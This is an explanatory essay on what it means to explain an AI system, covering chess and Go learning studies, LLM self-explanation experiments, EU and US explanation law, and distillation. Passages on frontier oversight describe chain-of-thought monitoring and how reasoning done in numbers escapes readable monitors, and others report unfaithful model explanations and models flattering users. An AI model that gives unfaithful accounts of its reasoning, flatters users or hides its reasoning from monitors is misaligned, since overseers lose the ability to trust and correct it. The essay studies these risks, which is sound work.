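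The test also has to limit the recipient's time. Suppose the person with the computer spends a week trying out applications, gives the computer back and then scores 75. Suppose also that a developer supplies both the weights and a lesson, and recipients score 85. A week with the weights alone would have produced 15 points of their improvement, so the lesson deserves credit for the other 10 and for any time it saves.

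### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The most ambitious test of this kind used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became much stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the best human players could learn ideas from the program that people didn't already have.

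Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a network with a search that explores possible continuations. The researchers looked for concepts that could account for the search preferring one continuation to another. They represented a concept as a list of numbers *v*, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives a score, written *v · z*, for how strongly the concept is present. Let z_t⁺ be the activations after *t* moves of the continuation AlphaZero chose, and z_t⁻ the activations after *t* moves of a worse one. The researchers required that

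v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T,

where *T* is the length of the continuation. The concept is then at least as strong throughout the chosen plan as in the alternative. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They added further inequalities for worse continuations that branched off later, and favoured lists in which most of the numbers were zero, to leave out irrelevant detail. Nobody had to name a concept or supply an example of it in advance.

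To find difficult ideas, the researchers took positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger, disagreed about the best move. They had also checked the method on concepts people had already labelled. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the inequalities held in 99% of new cases for the presence of a particular piece, and in 76% for a set of concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

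Many of the concepts found in this way were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

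They then tested for novelty by running thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games through the network and extracting the main patterns of activation from each set. A concept passed if, for every number of patterns compared, a combination of AlphaZero's patterns reproduced *v* more closely than a combination of the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 175 out of every 10,000 original concepts would have survived both filters. Passing the test makes it more likely that an idea was unusual in human play, but doesn't prove that no grandmaster had ever thought of it.

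Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each studied three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried to solve four puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones. The researchers didn't describe the concepts to them in words.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's move has weakened the position of Black's king. White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

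| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure both how well the grandmasters played and how well they could predict the program. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the usual calculation from these changes gives at least 0.3. The average improvement is still more than twice the recalculated standard error.

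A more serious weakness is that the researchers compared the student network with one that had studied random positions, but did not make a similar comparison for the grandmasters. Some of the grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and they describe the result as a proof of concept.

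It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. Their comments suggest that they followed AlphaZero's plans, and one called an idea useful but "not natural". But the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for each concept have in common, and they describe the concepts only tentatively. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a further doubt about using this approach in science. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

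If explaining is teaching, the study still counts as a modest success, because the grandmasters could do something new. They did this without the weights, since Google DeepMind hasn't shared AlphaZero's proprietary code.

### Go players after AlphaGo

There is much more data on what people have learned from Go programs. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. A move's score was

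100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move),

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. Scores changed comparatively little for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016.

Players also made new moves earlier in the game once superhuman programs existed. The researchers counted a move as new if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence nobody had played before. The quality of these moves rose by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.6 for other moves.

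The players could simply have memorised what the programs recommended. To test this, Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations. The professionals had apparently learned something that they could apply to unfamiliar positions, which is what the teaching view asks for. (KataGo was the judge, however, so a player who had picked up its mistakes would also have scored better.)

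Shin and colleagues left open exactly how the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes better evidence that they did cause it. Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The review also reports that play began to improve only after a free program came out in early 2017, and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

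Go players learned from programs whose weights nobody could read, which is good evidence for the benefits of releasing working copies. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, such programs are now everywhere in serious study, and amateurs as well as top players have noticeably improved. But the players had to do the learning themselves, by trying out moves and studying the replies, often for a long time. Under a rule that follows the teaching view, a developer could get credit for releasing a copy only if the intended recipients learned from it in the time allowed.

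### Language models that explain their own answers

Several recent studies test whether language models' verbal explanations help anybody predict what the models will do next. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with at most two details changed, once with the explanation and once without it. They saw the original answer both times, so an explanation couldn't help just by revealing it.

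For all 18 models, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

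The results were less encouraging when people made the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to related questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A persuasive but irrelevant detail led some volunteers to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

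An accuracy score can hide the harm an explanation does by making people overconfident. Suppose somebody is right 61% of the time and says they are 61% sure. Their average Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. After reading some explanations, they are right 63% of the time but say they are 90% sure, and their Brier score worsens to 0.31. (These confidence levels are invented, because the volunteers used a five-point scale.) A test should therefore score recipients' probabilities, so that it penalises explanations that mainly make people overconfident.

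Most of this research uses short answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

An explanation can also help without containing anything that only the model could know. Mayne and colleagues took the top three models from each of five families, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and replaced their explanations with those of other families' models that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models. They take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. If so, that knowledge accounts for a small part of the benefit, and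 an outsider who saw only the question and the answer could have supplied the rest.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different experiment. They trained two small models to predict how edits to prompts would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. A developer who relies on a system's account of itself may therefore pass on little more than a well-informed guess.

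### Letting the model teach

Both the grandmasters and Hong and Roth's volunteers had to learn from fixed material. Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models can do better by teaching people interactively. In **agentic interpretability**, a model keeps track of what a user knows and misunderstands, and uses this over several turns of conversation to help the user understand the model better. Its record may be just a note that the user said they were unfamiliar with gravitational waves, or it may be an organised map of what the user has grasped and what still confuses them.

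This could help people who don't know what to ask. A teacher who noticed that someone blamed flu on bad air would bring up viruses without being asked. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that chess grandmasters play their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected those moves.

However, a model that tracks what a user believes can also predict what the user would like to hear, so a pleasant series of lessons isn't evidence that the user has learned anything true. An inspector can partly guard against this by testing the user afterwards, without the model, on questions that neither the user nor the model has seen. A model that had seen the questions could coach the user to answer only those.

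### Choosing the recipient

One objection is that the result depends on who takes the test. A beginner would learn nothing from AlphaZero's puzzles. Hong and Roth also used language models as recipients. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

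A developer could exploit this requirement by choosing recipients who start at a low level and so have a lot to gain. If it wanted to disclose nothing, it could choose recipients who can't learn the material and report that nobody can learn it.

The rule should specify the recipients. Patent law has long relied on a skilled person whom the applicant doesn't choose, and a rule for AI could name several groups, such as doctors, patients and safety inspectors, and require a result for each. Separate results would show, for example, that an explanation works for doctors but fails for patients, which a single score would hide.

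The test is hard to run because people have to take it. Schut and colleagues kept their study small partly because top grandmasters have little time. Language models are much cheaper to test, but they aren't yet a good substitute for people. In Hong and Roth's study, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

### Good predictions from a false story

The other main objection is that a recipient may predict well for the wrong reasons. Suppose a bank's system refuses people from certain postcodes, but the bank says the system refuses people with low incomes. In 90 out of 100 ordinary applications, income and postcode lead to the same decision. Somebody who accepts the bank's explanation will predict those 90 decisions correctly and appear to understand the system.

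Defenders can reply that some false stories are worth teaching. Engineers use Newton's mechanics, which is wrong in detail, because they know roughly where it stops working. The bank's customers don't know where its story fails, so the inspector should test them on those cases. If the inspector picks 100 applications in which income and postcode point to different decisions, customers who believe the story will get every one wrong.

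For this the inspector has to think of postcodes, but Karvonen and colleagues show that AI can do much of the searching. Their system looks for surprising behaviour in a model and then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, at a total cost of one or two dollars. In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a short piece of code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 out of 30 answers. The system found that misleading variable names caused most of the errors. When it renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 answers. If the model were just bad at arithmetic, it would have made the same mistake whatever the variables were called.

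This test works when somebody can run the experiment and recognise the result, but even then it covers only some cases. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. For example, somebody who relied on the human simulator in the diamond vault could predict almost every video correctly and still miss the one theft that nobody can see.

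## The view that an explanation must let people contest or oversee a decision

On this view, an explanation is good enough if the person entitled to it can act on it. Most people affected by an AI system aren't interested in predicting what it will do next. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what they can do about it, so the explanation must let them challenge the refusal. It must also let an official who supervises the bank find and stop an unlawful practice.

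Courts and legislators have done the most to develop this view, because a right to challenge a decision is of little use to people who don't know the reasons for it. The view requires people to understand only as much of a system as matters to the decision they are contesting or overseeing.

### A refused phone contract

A woman in Austria, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in credit scores. The dispute eventually led to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law.)

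CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect somebody. It allows them in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can then contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

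The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. It had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this inadequate. But when CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new, so CK took the city to court.

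The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court also noticed that the information the company had given CK didn't fit the refusal. It indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

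The Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful" requires. The judges first compared translations of the GDPR and treated their different meanings as complementary. The word used means "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian, and "significant" in Spanish and Polish, while the English and German words can mean both "intelligible" and "valuable". The judges then considered the purpose of the right. Someone who can't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly contest it, so they concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

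The company therefore has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't do this through "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

By this standard, a company couldn't satisfy the GDPR by sending somebody a neural network's weights or a full trace. Under the ruling, a formula simple enough for an applicant to follow may still count as an explanation, since the judges wrote only about complex formulas.

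The CJEU also ruled that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the company had described to CK, the company has to explain the one behind the refusal. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU doesn't decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling to CK's case.

### Saying what would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which would be a **counterfactual explanation**.

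In an invented example, a company calculates

score = 400 + 0.04 × monthly income in euros + 5 × years at the current address − 60 × missed payments

and refuses anybody who scores below 450. An applicant earns €1,800 a month, has lived at the same address for two years and has one missed payment on file. The score is 400 + 72 + 10 − 60 = 422, which is 28 points too low.

| If this had been different | Score | Result |
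|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 422 | Refused |
| Monthly income of €2,500 | 450 | Accepted |
| Eight years at the address | 452 | Accepted |
| No missed payment | 482 | Accepted |

The applicant can use these facts without seeing the formula. An applicant who has always paid on time now knows that the company has a wrong record and that correcting it would reverse the decision. If the company had mentioned only the income, its letter would still have been true, but the applicant would never have found out about the record. The company doesn't know which of its data are wrong, so it can't safely choose one counterfactual and leave out the others. The CJEU's ruling helps because it also requires the explanation to let people understand which of their personal data the company used.

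A company can produce the same kind of statement for a neural network, without understanding the network, by changing an applicant's data and running it again. But the applicant may learn less from the statement. With the formula above, a higher income never hurts, but a network could accept the applicant at €2,500 and refuse them at €2,600. The company would have to try a range of incomes before telling anyone that earning more would help.

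Counterfactuals also reveal part of how a company calculates its scores. From the table, a competitor could infer that a year at the same address counts for about as much as €120 of monthly income. Companies therefore have some reason to invoke trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would expose a trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state can't exclude access as a general rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides, instead of the company, how much the person receives.

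### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a similar duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that citing internal policies or telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough.

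Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to mention it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether two years was too short or too long. The commentary also discourages giving more than four reasons, since a longer list is unlikely to help.

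Lenders therefore have to choose, and the commentary allows more than one way of choosing. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest short are the principal reasons. With invented averages, the applicant from the earlier example would look like this:

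| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 72 | 84 | 12 | 92 | 20 |
| Years at address | 10 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −52 | 8 | −15 | 45 |

The applicant's main problem is income when compared with people who only just passed, but the missed payment when compared with everybody. Both answers describe the same calculation accurately. The lender could list all three factors here, but in a system with fifty, the choice of comparison would determine what most applicants find out.

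On 12 May 2025, the CFPB also withdrew two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, a 2022 circular quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency warned that lenders can't excuse a violation by saying their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The second, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), addressed lenders who use AI and pick reasons from the agency's sample form even when none of them fits. The regulation and the commentary still stand, and the commentary makes no exception for models that are hard to understand. Lenders therefore still have the same duty, although the clearest statement of it has been withdrawn.

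A later change may matter more to applicants. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group much more than others, even unintentionally. An applicant can still get the same explanation, such as that length of residence counted against them, but can no longer use it to argue under Regulation B that the factor mostly excludes, say, people of one national origin.

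### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to explain AI systems to several recipients. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed some of these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table shows these duties as they stood in December 2026, with the GDPR and Regulation B for comparison.

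| Rule | Recipient | What the recipient must get | Does it apply? | Would a weights file be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Yes | No |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Instructions they can understand | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
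| AI Act, Article 53 | The AI Office, and companies that build on a general-purpose model | Documentation of the model | Yes, but older models have until August 2027 | No, but publishing weights exempts many open models |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally yes | No |

Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that lenders use to judge credit, to supply instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", the organisations that use the systems. This duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices.

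General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules. Developers must prepare technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. According to the law firm Cooley, these duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that developers who released a model before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

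A developer doesn't owe this documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. This exception doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. For other open models, the Act comes close to accepting a working copy as enough explanation. A company that builds on such a model gets the weights and some instructions, but has to find out for itself what the model does badly.

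Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to what CK needed. When someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision about a person, that person can ask them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a machine makes alone.

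However, a lender could comply with Article 86 without explaining much about the system. It could write that the system gave the applicant a score of 422, that an employee looked at the score and the application, and that the lender normally refuses people who score below 450. This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the applicant still doesn't know where the score came from. The lender may not know either, because it relies on the developer's instructions for this, and developers don't have to provide them until December 2027.

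It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union didn't postpone the article itself, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, except for some systems for public authorities. A bank with an older credit-scoring system therefore has a good argument that it doesn't owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

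### Proposals for the most advanced models

With the most advanced models, the main worry is that a system will do something dangerous that nobody notices in time, so the people who need an explanation are the developers and officials who must decide whether to release, restrict or switch off the system.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, says he would ideally like an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its weaknesses and ways users could get round its safeguards. The developer could scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. Amodei expected such scans to work within five to ten years but worried that very powerful models would arrive sooner.

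Amodei nevertheless opposes making these scans compulsory for now, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He would have the law require companies to disclose their safety practices, including "how they're using interpretability to test models before release". A company couldn't comply by publishing weights, which contain no information about how it tests them. But it could comply by truthfully reporting that it hardly uses interpretability, and the public would then learn something about the company but nothing more about the model. Amodei argues that such reports let companies learn from each other and show which of them behave responsibly, which are reasonable aims while the scans don't exist.

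Other researchers want to preserve a kind of explanation that many models already produce. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that overseers can use this text to catch misbehaviour. On some tasks a model must write down intermediate steps to reach the answer, so the text is part of its reasoning. If the most dangerous actions need long reasoning of this kind, and the model writes it in ordinary language, a reader has a chance to intervene. This argument doesn't apply to an explanation that a model writes only because a user asked for one, since training encourages the model to make such text look helpful and harmless.

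However, models don't have to reason in ordinary language. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes how their reasoning text can drift into a compressed style that suits the model but is hard for people to follow. When OpenAI reported on a case of misaligned behaviour by AI agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to some of the original reasoning from sub-agents, which are models that work on parts of a larger task. Readers need the translation to follow the reasoning and the original to check whether the developer translated it fairly. The same is true of messages that agents send each other, so a rule that covered only each model's private reasoning would miss part of what happened.

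The 2026 proposal recommends that developers provide "external access to raw reasoning traces and relevant base architecture specifications". A reasoning trace here means the text that the model writes, not a record of every arithmetic step. A weights file would not meet this recommendation, because it doesn't contain the reasoning behind any particular action. But some models now do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers that they never turn into words, which saves computing time. People can't read this raw reasoning, so a developer could hand over all of it without explaining what the model did.

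The proposal therefore also includes a readability score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings. Lists of numbers would presumably get a 0. The score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. The proposal treats those questions separately, because a developer could get a 4 by training its model to write clear and pleasant text that has little to do with its actions.

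Overseers can still partly inspect reasoning that a model does in numbers. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), researchers have partly recovered the intermediate steps of models that reason this way, and a probe has detected harmful reasoning in a deliberately corrupted model even when its output looked fine. With these methods, overseers work from a reconstruction instead of the text they previously had, so a rule requiring readable reasoning would make oversight easier, but developers would have to give up some efficiency.

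The best-known American bills of 2026 take other approaches. A bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also let the Department of Commerce suspend a model's deployment in an emergency (Whitford 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). PYMNTS reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight.

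A company couldn't meet these requirements with a weights file, although an auditor might want one. But reports and incident notices mostly cover what a company did or what went wrong, so a company could file them without anybody learning what its models know. Some legislators would rather ban the most capable systems. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would do so permanently and create a federal department to police the industry, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain. Officials enforcing such a ban would still have to judge what a given model can do, and they couldn't do that by reading its weights.

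### When a clear reason is false

A letter saying that an applicant was refused because of their income is easy to understand but may be untrue. CK's case could be an example. The company said that it had weighted her data equally and that her credit standing was good, which was simple but didn't fit the refusal. The CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", so a false account breaches the GDPR even if it is clear. But CK could see that something was wrong only because the account contradicted the decision. If the company had instead invented a bad score, she would have had no reason to doubt its account.

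The Vienna court's expert wanted to give CK enough material, including other people's scores, to check the calculation herself. Few applicants could do this, and it would mean disclosing data about strangers. Defenders of the legal view can propose instead that the applicant get a short explanation and that an authority with the power to demand full technical access check whether it is true.

European authorities already have such powers. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need from a company, and their staff must keep it confidential. The European Union gave the AI Office a similar power in 2026. The office can order companies to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", appoint independent experts, and fine companies that give it misleading information. The law lists access and explanations separately, so a company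 that has handed over its weights may still have to explain its system. According to Cooley, this power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities remain responsible for banks.

An authority with access to a system can check counterfactual explanations even if nobody can interpret the weights. Suppose a bank has told 1,000 refused applicants what income would have been enough. The authority can enter those incomes, leave everything else unchanged and run the system again. If the system still refuses 120 applicants, what the bank told them was false. By changing only the postcodes, the authority could also find out whether the bank secretly uses them, even if every statement about income was true. The weights file is useful as evidence about an explanation, although the applicants could have learned nothing from it.

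The check is simple because a loan application has a limited number of fields. A language model reads free text, which people can change in countless ways, and an authority can try only a few of them. The authority would have to rely more on the model's written reasoning and on researchers' reports about its internal workings, both of which may be wrong.

The legal view also does little to help people learn what a system knows about its subject. CK could win her case and get her phone contract without finding out why any of her data should predict whether she pays her bills. The American commentary expressly allows lenders to omit that explanation. And since nobody has a right to contest a move in a game of Go, a developer could keep everything KataGo knows secret without violating any of these rules.

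## Does knowledge passed between machines count? Distillation and shared caches

The GDPR and Regulation B entitle people to explanations, but a rule about sharing knowledge might not specify who must receive it. A developer could then teach another machine and report that the transfer had worked. A machine can be tested like any other recipient, and much more cheaply than a grandmaster. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters first tested each idea on a machine, but only to decide which ones were worth showing to people.

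### How one network teaches another

The usual method is **distillation**, in which engineers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They thought researchers had been slow to explore it because people tend to identify a model's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different network could have the same knowledge. They proposed to think of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which any suitable network could learn.

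The student learns from more than the teacher's final answers. A network that classifies pictures gives each category a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a much smaller one of being mistaken for a carrot. The probabilities of wrong answers therefore contain information about how the teacher generalises. They are usually too small to affect the student's training, so engineers raise the **temperature** *T* in the formula that turns scores *z* into probabilities:

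qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With invented scores for the BMW, this works as follows:

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 4 | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 |
| Student's score | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Student's probability, T = 4 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, the student's loss is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. At *T* = 4 the loss is 0.707, while a perfect copy of the teacher's probabilities would score 0.680. Treating trucks and carrots alike therefore adds 0.027 to the student's loss. At *T* = 1 the same mistake would add only 0.003, and with only the label "BMW", the loss would not depend on whether the student distinguished trucks from carrots.

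When engineers also know the right answers, they usually combine two losses:

L = α(−ln q_correct) + (1 − α)T²(−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ).

The first part uses a temperature of 1, and the second uses the higher temperature for both networks. The factor *T²* compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the second part's influence on training by roughly the same factor. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

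Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It did badly on 3s at first, mostly because it had learned that they never occur. After the researchers corrected this by adjusting a single number, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Since it had never seen a 3 in training, it must have learned what one looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

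This is strong evidence that knowledge passed from one network to the other. But the smaller network still has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 2.4 million in the larger one, so it is hardly easier for a person to understand.

### Good marks with different answers

A student can also do as well as its teacher without copying it closely. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student's accuracy from its **fidelity**, how closely its outputs match the teacher's. Their teacher was a group of five networks that together sorted photographs into 100 categories. Even with the best of many training recipes, a student trained to imitate the group gave the same answer for only 86% of new photographs.

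Some of this agreement would occur without distillation. If two models each get 80% of answers right, they must agree at least 60% of the time, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore also tested students trained by a different teacher. These often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Fidelity was low even when the student and teacher had the same design, so the students' size wasn't what kept them from matching their teachers. In one such experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of its own training examples after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's weights were a perfect solution, but training didn't find it. Training did find it when the researchers started the student from a blend of random numbers and at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights.

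Later measurements on harder tasks mostly support the original finding, though fidelity can be high on easy tasks. A small digit-reading network, trained on enough images, agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement always fell short of 100%, though students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation when data was scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation in language models between how often students agreed with their teachers and how well they did. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the relation was negative. The students' reasoning also had little in common with their teachers', even when distillation had improved their results.

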